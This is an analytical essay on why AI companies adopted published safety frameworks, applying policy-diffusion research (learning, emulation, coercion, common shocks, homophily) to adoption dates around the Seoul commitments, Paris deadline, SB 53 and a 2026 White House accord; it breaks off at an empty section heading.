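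Learning, emulation and competition are harder to tell apart among AI companies than among cities or states, because the same few adopters can matter for all three. In April 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. They were the only companies with any experience of the practice, and they were also two of the most prominent developers and two of Google DeepMind's closest rivals. Any variable measuring Google DeepMind's exposure to those two adoptions would therefore fit all three mechanisms.

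### Measuring results and social pressure directly

Some researchers have answered the objection by measuring success directly. In *Learning From Others*, Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet (2009) used event-history models to study the adoption, in 19 wealthy countries, of a reform that pays hospitals a fixed sum for each patient based on the diagnosis. Their models included a measure of how the reform had turned out elsewhere. Countries were more likely to adopt it when others' experience suggested that it controlled public spending on health, and when their existing system worked badly.

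They had expected learning to matter less over time, as the reform became something that every modern health system was supposed to have, but it mattered more. This is a reason not to assume, as diffusion researchers often do, that late adopters are mostly emulating, since late adopters also have the most evidence to learn from.

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, similarly studied pairs of US states and their children's health insurance programs between 1998 and 2001. States were more likely to copy successful programs than failed ones. Evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for changes that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did.

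Marketing researchers have tried to separate learning from social pressure by looking at who influences whom. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Choi (2011), in *Distinguishing among Mechanisms of Social Contagion in New Product Adoption*, studied doctors in three US cities during the first 17 months after the launch of a new drug. According to a summary by MSI (2013), the marketing institute that issued the paper, doctors who want to know a drug's risks and benefits would be expected to listen to experts they trust, while pressure to conform would come mostly from a doctor's immediate group. The study found evidence of both learning and pressure to conform.

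*Social Contagion in New Product Trial and Repeat* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Lee, 2015) used repeat prescriptions to help distinguish learning from conformity. It found that well-connected, high-prescribing doctors influenced whether others first tried a risky drug, but not whether they kept prescribing it. Immediate colleagues influenced both. A doctor who has already used a drug needs less information about it from others, so influence that persists after the first use looks more like pressure to conform.

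System cards allow a similar comparison, because a company decides with each release whether to publish one. After several cards, it knows what they take to produce and how people respond to them. If its rate of publication still rises and falls with that of its peers, it probably isn't learning from those peers.

To study how results affected the spread of safety frameworks, a researcher would need a dated record of each time a company reported that its framework had caught a dangerous ability, delayed a release or won over a customer. The researcher could then check whether the remaining companies became more likely to adopt after good news and less likely after bad. However, companies choose what to disclose, so the record would lean toward good news. Only eleven adoptions followed Anthropic's, seven of them within two months, which leaves little variation for such a model to explain.

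Emulation is harder to measure directly, and Gilardi suggests looking for its side effects. As a practice becomes the norm, the burden of justification shifts from its supporters to its opponents. A researcher could look for this shift in interviews, press questions and company statements. The most informative cases would be developers that never signed the Seoul pledge. People may criticize a signatory without a framework simply for breaking its promise, but a non-signatory would have to explain why it lacks one only if frameworks had become expected of every serious developer.

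For competition, Gilardi recommends placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. He cites a study finding that laws against human trafficking spread between countries with many road connections, apparently because a crackdown in one country diverts traffickers to the next. Road connections did not predict the spread of laws against money laundering, a crime that doesn't depend on roads. An analyst of AI companies could check whether companies that share customers adopt frameworks at about the same time, and then whether they do the same with practices their customers have no reason to care about. If they do, the timing probably reflects other similarities between the companies rather than competition for customers.

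## Coercion, commitments and deadlines

*Coercion* is a fourth mechanism of diffusion, in which an actor adopts a practice because a more powerful body requires it or threatens a cost. Shipan and Volden give the example of US states that lowered their speed limits and raised their drinking ages because the federal government would otherwise have withheld highway money. Governments also pressed AI companies for safety practices throughout the years in which safety frameworks spread, with anything from polite requests to laws with fines:

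| Date | Government move | What companies were to do | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Red-team models, report publicly on them, and six other things | "Immediately" | None |
| September 2023 | UK request | Describe their safety policies in nine areas | Before the November summit | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework | Paris summit, February 10, 2025 | None |
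| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Write a safety framework and give it to the regulator | From August 2, 2025 | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

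The White House commitments are the least relevant to safety frameworks, because none of the eight was a promise to publish one. One covered red teaming by both staff and outsiders for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies were making the commitments "immediately", so there was no later date around which adoptions might cluster.

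The first of the nine areas in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is "responsible capability scaling". The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that this means deciding ahead of time which risks to monitor and how dangerous a model must be before the company slows down or pauses. This is close to a definition of a safety framework, so when OpenAI announced in late October 2023 that it was developing its Preparedness Framework, it was answering a government that had just asked about this practice. The government gave only the month of its request, September, so we can't tell whether it came before or after Anthropic's policy of September 19.

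All seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July quickly answered the request by describing their policies. The request was much less effective at getting them to adopt a framework, as only two of the six besides Anthropic published one in the next seven months.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories with the most capable models must give their framework to the EU's AI Office, but at most have to publish a summary. A company could therefore comply fully and never appear in a study that defines adoption as publication.

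### Whether a promise counts as coercion

The Seoul pledge came from governments and set a deadline, but the UK government's published text has no penalty for missing it. Companies have broken similar promises without formal punishment. At Britain's summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet provided access.

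Companies can make voluntary commitments under threat of regulation. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) notes that the White House announced the commitments alongside plans for an executive order and legislation. A company might well have signed in the hope of avoiding something stricter.

Signing a promise and keeping it are separate decisions. A company might sign under pressure and then publish what it promised because breaking its word would look bad. Another might sign willingly and then do nothing until a week before the deadline. Adoption dates can show whether the deadline mattered, but they provide little evidence of why the company signed.

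The term coercion is clearest when it covers only cases in which a government threatens identifiable consequences. By that definition, SB 53 is coercive, the Seoul pledge is not, and the White House commitments are borderline. An analyst can record requests, dated promises and laws as separate variables and compare their estimated effects.

Laws don't always put more pressure on companies than promises do. California's law requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, so the maximum fine for a violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. For some companies, the embarrassment of missing a deadline that heads of government had announced may have been worse than the fine.

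### Bunching before a deadline

A deadline should lead the companies it covers to adopt slowly at first and then bunch together just before the date, while other companies should show no such rush. Covered companies have reason to wait because writing a framework takes work, later adopters can read their rivals' versions first, and waiting has almost no downside until the deadline.

A hazard model can express this by adding two terms to the baseline:

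log [h(i,t) / (1 − h(i,t))] = a(t) + d × covered(i) + e × covered(i) × near(t)

Here covered(i) is 1 for companies under the requirement, and near(t) is 1 in the month or two around the deadline. The coefficient d captures any general difference between the two groups, such as a greater willingness to publish. The coefficient e measures how much more the odds rise near the deadline for covered companies than for the others. Without the uncovered companies, the model cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of anything else that happened around the same time.

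The Paris deadline allows a rough test. Of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul in May 2024, twelve had no framework at the start of February 2025, and six of those twelve published one that month. The comparison group is seven companies that never signed at Seoul: DeepSeek, Alibaba, and five that had signed the White House commitments in September 2023 (Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI). METR lists none of the seven as having published a framework. With no adoptions in that group, the model can't produce a finite estimate of e, but we can still calculate a probability by counting combinations. If the six adopters had been drawn at random from the twelve signatories and seven non-signatories, the chance that all six would be signatories is 924 in 27,132, or 3.4%.

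That result depends on five companies that mostly don't build the most advanced models and may never have considered a framework. With only DeepSeek and Alibaba for comparison, the chance rises to 31%. The signatories also chose to sign, so they were probably already more willing to publish.

The timing of publication is stronger evidence that the commitments had an effect than the difference between signatories and non-signatories is. Signatories may have been more willing to publish anyway, but that would not explain why so many waited about nine months and then published in the same few weeks.

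The pattern of adoption after a deadline also helps to distinguish a promise from a law. If fines continue until a company complies, latecomers still have a reason to adopt. If the only consequence is embarrassment, most of it comes when the date passes, and a company that has already endured it has little reason to hurry. Six original signatories still had no framework at the end of February 2025, and none of them published one in the rest of the year. We would expect this of a promise without penalties, but these companies were probably also the least willing from the start.

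The deadline seems to have affected publication more than content. In the Seoul text, companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Yet only four of the nine frameworks published after the Seoul text, up to March 2025, had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting development.

SB 53 is less useful for studying first adoptions. The developers it most obviously covers, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, had all published frameworks before it took effect, which left hardly any developers for it to prompt to adopt one. Its influence is more likely to show up in revisions of the kind the Future of Life Institute found, where five large developers updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

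### Acting before a law takes effect

Companies know about most laws before they take effect, and an analyst who ignores this can get the direction of a law's effect wrong. Suppose a study follows ten companies for 18 months. Legislators announce a law at the start of month 7, and it takes effect at the start of month 13. Six companies publish a framework in month 12. The other four are exempt from the law and never publish one.

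| Law counted from | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| The date it takes effect | 6 in 120 company-months (5%) | 0 in 24 (0%) |
| The date of the announcement | 0 in 60 company-months (0%) | 6 in 84 (7%) |

In the first row, the law seems to have stopped companies from adopting. In fact it caused every adoption there was.

Real laws don't have a single announcement date. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and publish safety protocols. The governor vetoed it at the end of September. A company planning its framework that summer might have been preparing for SB 1047, for Paris or for both. In February 2025, four months after the veto, the successor bill, SB 53, did not yet require publishing a framework. Anticipation of a Californian law is therefore a poor explanation for the February cluster.

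Companies may also have been acting in anticipation of European law, and this is harder to rule out. Drafts of the EU code had included a safety framework since late 2024, so companies in Europe's market had a reason to start writing one. But the duties behind the code would not apply until August 2025, so that date can't explain why companies published their frameworks in the week before the Paris summit.

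Expecting a rule can also delay adoption. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes an executive order that asked companies to give the government early access to their models. The voluntary review period shrank from 90 days in an earlier version to 30 in the one President Trump signed in June 2026. A company that had rushed to prepare for the earlier version would have done more than it needed to. If companies think they can get a requirement weakened, the adoption hazard may fall after the requirement is announced and rise only when the final terms are clear.

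### When a law makes adoption less likely

In their study of antismoking laws in 675 cities, Shipan and Volden also measured the effect of the state already restricting smoking in the same way, and of it having *preempted* local laws, meaning it forbade cities to make their own. A state restriction cut a city's odds of adopting the same restriction by 26%, and preemption cut them by 94%. Unlike the coefficient on emulation, these effects hardly changed when Shipan and Volden added the other mechanisms to the model.

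Both effects are negative, although people usually expect coercion to make adoption more likely. The effects are negative because a city gains little by banning smoking in restaurants once its state has done so, and under preemption a stricter city law may have no force.

For AI companies, the effect of regulation should usually have the opposite sign from the 26% figure. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish its own framework instead of supplying one for it, just as the threat of losing highway money made states change their own laws.

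A law could still discourage voluntary safety policies. A developer just below California's revenue threshold might drop its plan for a voluntary framework because it takes the exemption to mean that nobody expects one. A large developer might let an ambitious voluntary policy lapse once it has a document that meets the legal minimum. It is therefore better to test for an effect in either direction than to assume a positive one, and to estimate the effect separately for covered and exempt companies.

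The antismoking research also includes a case of bunching. North Carolina preempted local smoking rules because it wanted fewer of them, but it gave local governments three months to pass rules that would remain valid. They passed 89 in those three months, compared with 16 in all the time before. Bunching shows that a deadline mattered, but an analyst has to read the terms to know whether the deadline was for complying with a requirement or for adopting a rule before a ban.

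Some of the apparent effect behind the 94% figure could also come from which places were left when preemption began. When a window like North Carolina's opens before preemption, the places most eager for a law adopt one during the window and leave the risk set. The rest might have adopted slowly even without preemption.

### Companies that shape the rules

Lower levels of government also influence higher ones. Shipan and Volden, in *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), studied whether city antismoking laws led states to pass their own. They considered two possibilities. In a *snowball effect*, local laws show that a policy is workable and popular, so the state becomes more likely to act. In a *pressure valve effect*, the people who most wanted a law get it locally and stop lobbying the state, making the state less likely to act.

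They followed all fifty states from 1975 to 2000 and found that the direction of the effect depended on state politics. Local laws were more likely to lead to a state law in states with professional legislatures, which have larger staffs and longer sessions, and in states with strong health advocates. In states without these, local laws tended not to spread to the state level. An analyst who averaged over all the states could have found no effect, because the opposing effects would partly cancel out.

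Company practice plausibly encouraged governments to adopt AI rules, a snowball effect. When the UK Government recommended responsible capability scaling in October 2023, it described the practice as "something several are already putting into action". Its announcement at the end of the Seoul summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

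The history of SB 53 fits the same pattern. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor convened a group of experts, who recommended greater transparency in June 2025. The bill's sponsor then added the duty to publish a framework. Twelve companies already had one by then. The law includes the legislature's finding that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, saying it would formalize what leading companies already did. Shipan and Volden would also expect a snowball in California because its legislature is full-time and well staffed.

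As with the Seoul pledge, a developer that publishes under SB 53 may therefore be responding indirectly to Anthropic. Company practice is less likely to influence the exact date of a deadline than to influence what the rule requires. It may have affected what governments asked for at Seoul, but it is unlikely to have set the date of France's summit.

Voluntary action could also relieve the pressure for a law. At the White House on September 29, 2026, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by AI companies (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord that he and the companies signed that day also says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, so those steps could either reduce the pressure for a law or lead to one.

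### A prediction for December 31, 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed this agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the results. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, notes that the accord had no penalties or timeline, and that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

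The deadlines came on December 3. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. The commitments are still voluntary. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

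It isn't clear how much pressure the companies are under. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Trump's task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord and circulated the draft, so "coercion" seems the wrong word for Meta, at least. It may fit a company that signed because its rivals and the president were in the room.

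Because the date has not yet arrived, an analyst can still write down a prediction. The event needs a strict definition, such as a public statement after September 29 that names an outside auditor and puts the accord's controls within its remit. Otherwise a company could count a firm that already tests its models, and Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form. The different explanations then predict different results:

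| Main influence on hiring | The six signatories | Microsoft and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Strong government pressure | Five or six name an auditor by December 31, mostly in the last two weeks | No rush |
| A dated promise, kept about as well as at Seoul | About three name one by December 31 | No rush |
| The example of the first company to hire | Others follow it at intervals, with no cluster at the deadline | They follow too, probably in 2027 |

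The figure of three comes from the original Seoul signatories. Thirteen of them had no framework when they signed, and seven of those had published one by the end of the month it was due. If the six met their deadline at the same rate, the chance that five or more would be on time is about 15%, so that result would suggest stronger pressure than at Seoul.

The comparison with Microsoft and Amazon is weak because there are only two of them. If all six signatories hire an auditor by the deadline and neither of the others does, the probability of that split would be 1 in 28, or 3.6%, had the six adopters been drawn at random from the eight companies. If one signatory misses the date, the probability that all five adopters would be signatories rises to 11%. Microsoft and Amazon also chose not to sign, perhaps because they didn't want an auditor. It would be more informative if either of them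 did name one in late December. The deadline doesn't apply to them, so an analyst would have to look for another cause, such as pressure from customers or the example of their rivals.

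## Common causes and independent decisions

When it starts to rain, people on a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time. The sociologist Max Weber used this example to show that people can act alike without responding to each other, because they are all responding to the rain. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) quote it in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, which overturned one of the best-known findings about how new practices spread.

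A *common shock* is an event that pushes many companies toward adoption at once, without any of them influencing another. The Paris deadline was unusually easy to spot because governments had announced it nine months ahead. Most common shocks have no date announced in advance, and an analyst who leaves them out of a model can easily mistake their effects for influence between companies.

### The doctors and the drug company

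In the mid-1950s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities adopted tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They used prescription records for 125 doctors and asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice and discussion. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard example of social influence, in which doctors adopted a drug because their colleagues had.

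Van den Bulte and Lilien doubted that doctors had needed much persuading. Tetracycline resembled antibiotics that they already prescribed, had fewer side effects and cost patients the same. Lederle, the first company to sell it, had a budget for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, or about two a week, on top of visits from salesmen and advertisements in most medical journals. When interviewers asked 87 adopters where they had first heard of the drug, 52% named salesmen and 10% named colleagues. (Colleagues mattered more later on. They were the last source of information before adoption for 28% of these doctors, more than any other source.)

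To test their suspicion, Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted a monthly logit model of the hazard to 121 of the doctors, 105 of whom adopted within 17 months. They measured a doctor's exposure to colleagues in two ways. One was the share of the doctor's own advisers and discussion partners who had adopted. The other gave more weight to colleagues with the same contacts as the doctor, whom the doctor might copy for fear of losing status. They ran each with their own version of the measure and with a version by the sociologist Ronald Burt. Then they added the amount of tetracycline advertising in three medical journals:

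| Exposure to colleagues | Coefficient without marketing | Coefficient with marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers and discussion partners, own version | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Advisers and discussion partners, Burt's version | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| Colleagues with the same contacts, own version | 0.98 | −0.44 |
| Colleagues with the same contacts, Burt's version | 0.81 | 0.03 |

When the model leaves out marketing, all four coefficients are positive. The coefficient of 0.64 is significant only at the 10% level, and the others at the 1% level or better. The four coefficients imply that the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with maximum exposure as for a doctor with none. When the model includes marketing, none of the four is significant and two are negative.

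The advertising figure is the same for every doctor in a given month, so the model can't compare doctors who saw more advertising with doctors who saw less. Within any one month, doctors with more adopting colleagues were not significantly more likely to adopt. The hazard rose over the first several months, as did Lederle's accumulated advertising and the number of adopters. Advertising could have caused that rise, but so could influence from earlier adopters that reached all the doctors equally. Van den Bulte and Lilien preferred the advertising explanation mainly because of what they knew about the drug and how doctors said they had heard of it.

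They also concede that their model could miss a moderate effect of colleagues. If advertising made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues then persuaded them to use it, a model that treats adoption as a single step might attribute the whole effect to advertising. The safest reading is that the famous data neither showed social influence nor ruled it out.

### METR as a promoter

METR promoted safety frameworks to many companies at once, much as Lederle promoted tetracycline to many doctors. A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR published a guide with sample language for each part of a framework, from the limits on dangerous abilities to the procedure for pausing. The guide also gave advice on much simpler policies for developers not building the most advanced models. METR meant safety frameworks to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people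 who thought it was too early to worry. Such a proposal could persuade very different companies without any of them looking at what the others did.

Some of the promotion was more direct. METR reports that it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot risk assessments. G42 built its framework with METR and SaferAI. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a ready-made text written as if by an imaginary developer, and METR placed it in the public domain so that anyone could copy it.

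Anthropic acknowledged a debt to METR, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also describes its commitments as designed in the spirit of emerging government policy. The same government policy could have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind directly.

The record fits METR's influence at least as well as Anthropic's. Four of the nineteen Seoul signatories other than Anthropic are on METR's list of partners, and all four published a framework. If the eleven publishers had been drawn at random from the nineteen, the chance of including all four partners would be 8.5%. The two companies that published before Seoul, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are both partners. The chance that two companies drawn at random from the nineteen would both be partners is 6 in 171, or 3.5%. The same calculation for companies that had signed the White House commitments in July 2023 gives 9%.

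I wouldn't put much weight on these percentages, though.

METR doesn't say when the partnerships began, so some may have started after the company had published its framework. METR also had good reason to seek out the largest developers, which may have adopted frameworks early for reasons of their own. G42 must be excluded from the count because it worked with METR on the framework itself, so including it would mean using adoption to predict adoption.

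Unlike Lederle, METR based its later material partly on what companies had already done. Its 2025 example framework draws mainly on the EU code of practice and secondarily on METR's survey of published frameworks. A company that copied the example might therefore be borrowing from Anthropic without knowing it. As with the Seoul pledge, an analyst who subtracts METR's effect will also subtract any influence Anthropic had through METR.

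### One public move and the calendar

Some algebra shows why adoption dates can't separate a public move from a common shock. Take the logit model of the hazard again, and let move(t) be 0 in the months before Anthropic published its policy and 1 in the months after. Every company could read the policy on the same day, so move(t) has the same value for all of them:

log [h(i,t) / (1 − h(i,t))] = a(t) + b × trait(i) + c × move(t)

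For any number k, adding k × move(t) to the baseline a(t) cancels the effect of reducing c to c − k, so the model predicts exactly the same probability for every company in every month. A large c with a flat baseline therefore fits the data just as well as a c of zero with a baseline that jumps in September 2023, and collecting data on more companies or more months wouldn't distinguish between them.

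Suppose the log odds of adopting rise from −4.0 before a public move to −3.3 after it, so the monthly hazard rises from 1.8% to 3.6%. The move may have caused the whole increase of 0.7. Or it may have had no effect, and a frightening new model caused the increase. Or the move may have discouraged companies from adopting, with an effect of −0.3, while the new model added 1.0.

The way out is to find companies that differ in how strongly the move reached them. Let w(i) be company i's exposure to Anthropic, measured by shared customers, for example, and replace the last term with c × w(i) × move(t). For two companies i and j, the baseline now drops out of the comparison:

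(change in log odds for i) − (change in log odds for j) = c × (w(i) − w(j))

If close rivals (exposure 1) rise by 1.1 and distant companies (exposure 0) rise by 0.4, then c is 0.7 and the common shock accounts for the other 0.4.

This works only if the shock would have moved both groups equally. A powerful new chatbot probably worried Google more than it worried Naver, and Google was also the closer rival of Anthropic. If the shock adds s(i) to company i's log odds, we can estimate only the sum c × w(i) + s(i) from the data, and the estimate of c will be too high whenever the companies closest to Anthropic are also the most sensitive to the shock. For first frameworks, there is also no period before Anthropic's policy, so we can't separate the effect of closeness to Anthropic from the effect of any lasting trait that close rivals share.

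### Shocks that reached every company

Several events between 2022 and 2025 could have pushed many AI companies toward a safety framework. The last column of this table lists the companies that first published one within 90 days:

| Date | Event | First frameworks in the next 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model | None |
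| May 30, 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | None |
| July 21, 2023 | White House commitments | Anthropic |
| November 1, 2023 | Britain's AI Safety Summit opens | OpenAI |
| May 21, 2024 | Seoul summit opens | Naver and probably Magic |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length | None, unless Magic published late |
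| January 20, 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a rival reasoning model | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia |
| February 10, 2025 | Paris summit opens | xAI, Nvidia and perhaps Cohere |

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model is very unlikely to have been the most influential event in the history of safety frameworks, although the last column alone suggests it was. Meta published its framework 14 days after R1 came out, which is too soon to have written it in response, and the Seoul pledge had already set a deadline for companies to publish.

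GPT-4 is a more serious candidate for a common cause. Anthropic published its policy 189 days after GPT-4's release, and OpenAI published its framework 279 days after. If companies need six to nine months to understand a jump in capability and write a policy, both documents could be responses to GPT-4, and OpenAI would just have been slower. The dates fit this explanation about as well as they fit the one in which OpenAI followed Anthropic.

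Models also improve continuously, and releases are only the visible steps. A company has little to put in a safety framework while its models can't do anything very dangerous, and more to put in it every year. Van den Bulte and Lilien cite earlier warnings that this kind of gradual change can inflate the estimated influence of earlier adopters, just as growing acceptance of lotteries could have inflated the estimated effect of neighboring states.

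### How independent decisions form a curve

A steady trend can produce the S-shaped curve that researchers associate with diffusion. Van den Bulte and Lilien give the example of a product whose price falls by the same amount each month. If the highest prices people will pay follow a normal distribution, sales start slowly, speed up and level off, even though buyers ignore one another.

The same thing can happen with capabilities instead of prices. Imagine 100 companies, each of which publishes a framework when the best AI models reach a level that worries its managers. Capability rises by one point a month, and the companies' thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of 4:

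| | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that have published | 2 | 16 | 50 | 84 | 98 |
| Share of remaining companies that published in the last four months | 2% | 14% | 40% | 68% | 88% |

The hazard of adoption rises along with the number of earlier adopters. A model that measures exposure by that number and assumes a constant baseline hazard would estimate strong influence even if the companies never looked at each other.

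The frameworks' publication dates don't follow this curve closely, because so many came out around the Paris deadline. But differing thresholds could well explain why the few early companies published when they did.

Actors that learn only from their own experience can also produce patterns that look like diffusion. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) modeled governments choosing between policies whose political leanings are known but whose benefits are initially unknown. They compared a version in which governments learn about the benefits only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from each other's experiments. The two versions are so similar that Volden, Ting and Carpenter think much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

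The versions do differ in places, and the differences suggest tests. When actors can learn from each other, some have a reason to wait while others take the risk of trying something new. Influence on safety frameworks could therefore show up as delay. A company that would have written a framework in 2023 if it had no one to learn from might have waited a year to see how Anthropic's turned out. An analyst who looks only for quick followers would count that company as evidence against influence.

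### A false positive in a simulation

Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, checked a standard statistical test against simulated data in which the right answer was known. Adam placed 49 imaginary states on a seven-by-seven grid and started each with the less effective of two policies. In each of ten periods, a state could keep its policy or switch. In one scenario, states judged the policies only by their own experience, so there was no diffusion. In the other, they relied mainly on the experience of up to eight neighbors. Adam ran each scenario 100 times with accurate information about how well the policies worked and 100 times with random errors in that information.

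The test was a logistic regression of a state's policy on the share of its neighbors that had the better one. Adam applied it to a single run of each kind, with 490 observations (49 states in ten periods):

| States learn from | Information | Coefficient on neighbors | Standard error | Was the test right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own experience | Accurate | 1.63 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Mainly their neighbors | Accurate | 5.61 | 0.84 | Yes |
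| Their own experience | With errors | 2.22 | 0.74 | No |
| Mainly their neighbors | With errors | 2.81 | 0.46 | Yes |

In the third row, the test found diffusion, significant at the 1% level, where there was none. Taken at face value, the coefficient of 2.22 means that the odds of having the better policy were about nine times as high for a state whose neighbors all had it as for a state whose neighbors all lacked it. The estimate does not differ significantly from the 2.81 in the row below, where states did learn from each other.

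Errors sometimes make a state underrate its old policy and try the new one sooner. More states then adopt in a short time, and once most states have adopted, most adopters inevitably have neighbors that have adopted too. Adam concludes that looking for clusters is risky when a large share of actors adopt within a short period. This applies to the Seoul signatories, six of which published in one month.

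The regression used only one run, so it shows that this error can happen but not how often. Adam also warns against concluding that such tests always fail, since a different specification might have got the answer right. For instance, the regression had no term for time, so the coefficient on neighbors probably reflected some of the general rise in adoption.

### Mirrors and groups

Comparing groups of companies instead of months faces what the economist Charles Manski called the *reflection problem*. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, illustrates it with an observer who doesn't understand mirrors and sees a person and a mirror image move together. Observation alone can't establish whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. People in a group likewise tend to behave alike, either because the group's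 behavior affects its members or because the members have similar traits and circumstances.

The problem remains even when the researcher has measured every relevant trait. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, starts with a simple linear model, which for companies could read:

score = β × (average score of the group) + γ × (the company's own safety staff)

Here the score rates the quality of a company's safety framework, β measures the influence of the group, and γ measures the effect of the company's own staff. Taking the average of both sides over the group and rearranging gives:

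average score = γ × (average safety staff) / (1 − β)

Suppose that every company selling mainly to consumers has 10 safety staff and a score of 20, while every company selling mainly to governments has 20 safety staff and a score of 40. Two explanations fit these scores perfectly. In the first, each staff member adds two points and companies ignore each other (γ = 2, β = 0). In the second, each staff member adds one point, and each company's score also rises by half of its group's average score (γ = 1, β = 0.5), which gives 10 + 10 = 20 for the consumer group and 20 + 20 = 40 for the government group.

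The researcher can avoid this problem if staff numbers vary within each group and also differ on average between groups. Differences between companies in the same group then give γ, and differences between groups give γ/(1 − β). But this assumes that the groups don't differ in any unmeasured way and that the researcher has put the companies into the right groups. Manski shows that a researcher who doesn't already know how people form their reference groups can't infer it from their behavior. No one knows whether xAI, for example, compares itself with Anthropic, Meta or nobody.

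Adoption dates help somewhat, because a company can't be influenced by a framework that doesn't exist yet, and Manski's model doesn't include timing. But their usefulness is limited because companies often know what their rivals are planning, and may respond before a rival's framework is published.

### When similar companies are also connected

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that observational data can't in general separate the effects of influence from those of homophily when the similarity between people is unmeasured. *Homophily* is the tendency of similar people to form ties. They give the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, they may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under them.

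Suppose the founders of two companies both worry a great deal about catastrophic risks. Because of that worry, researchers move between the companies, their executives talk often, and each company writes a safety framework, one in March and the other in June. The tie between the companies predicts the second adoption and could be mistaken for its cause, but the June framework would have appeared on the same day even if they had never been in contact.

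Controlling for company size or revenue doesn't solve this. The analyst would have to measure either everything about the founders' worry that affects their frameworks or everything about it that affects their ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that this is generally impossible without very rich and expensive data. AI companies are few enough that a researcher could collect such data on each, but with only a dozen adoptions, a statistical model can't adjust for twenty traits.

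A cleverer test uses one-way ties. If a small developer watches Anthropic closely and Anthropic ignores it, Anthropic's behavior should predict the small developer's but not the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas checked this test by simulating 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of the networks, the estimated effect was still larger in the expected direction, whereas an unbiased comparison would give about half. The bias arose because the people whom others named as friends differed systematically from the people who named them. A similar bias could arise among AI companies, because the leading ones also differ from the companies that watch them.

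Researchers can also mistake influence for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people a fixed trait that had no effect on their choices, and let them copy their contacts, who mostly shared the trait. After a while the trait predicted the choices. Similarly, if developers that sell to banks and hospitals mainly watch each other, a framework could spread among them by imitation, and a researcher might conclude that cautious customers had caused its adoption. Adding more company traits to a model therefore doesn't necessarily make its estimate of influence more accurate, since the model may attribute some of the effect of influence to those traits.

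### What an analyst can do

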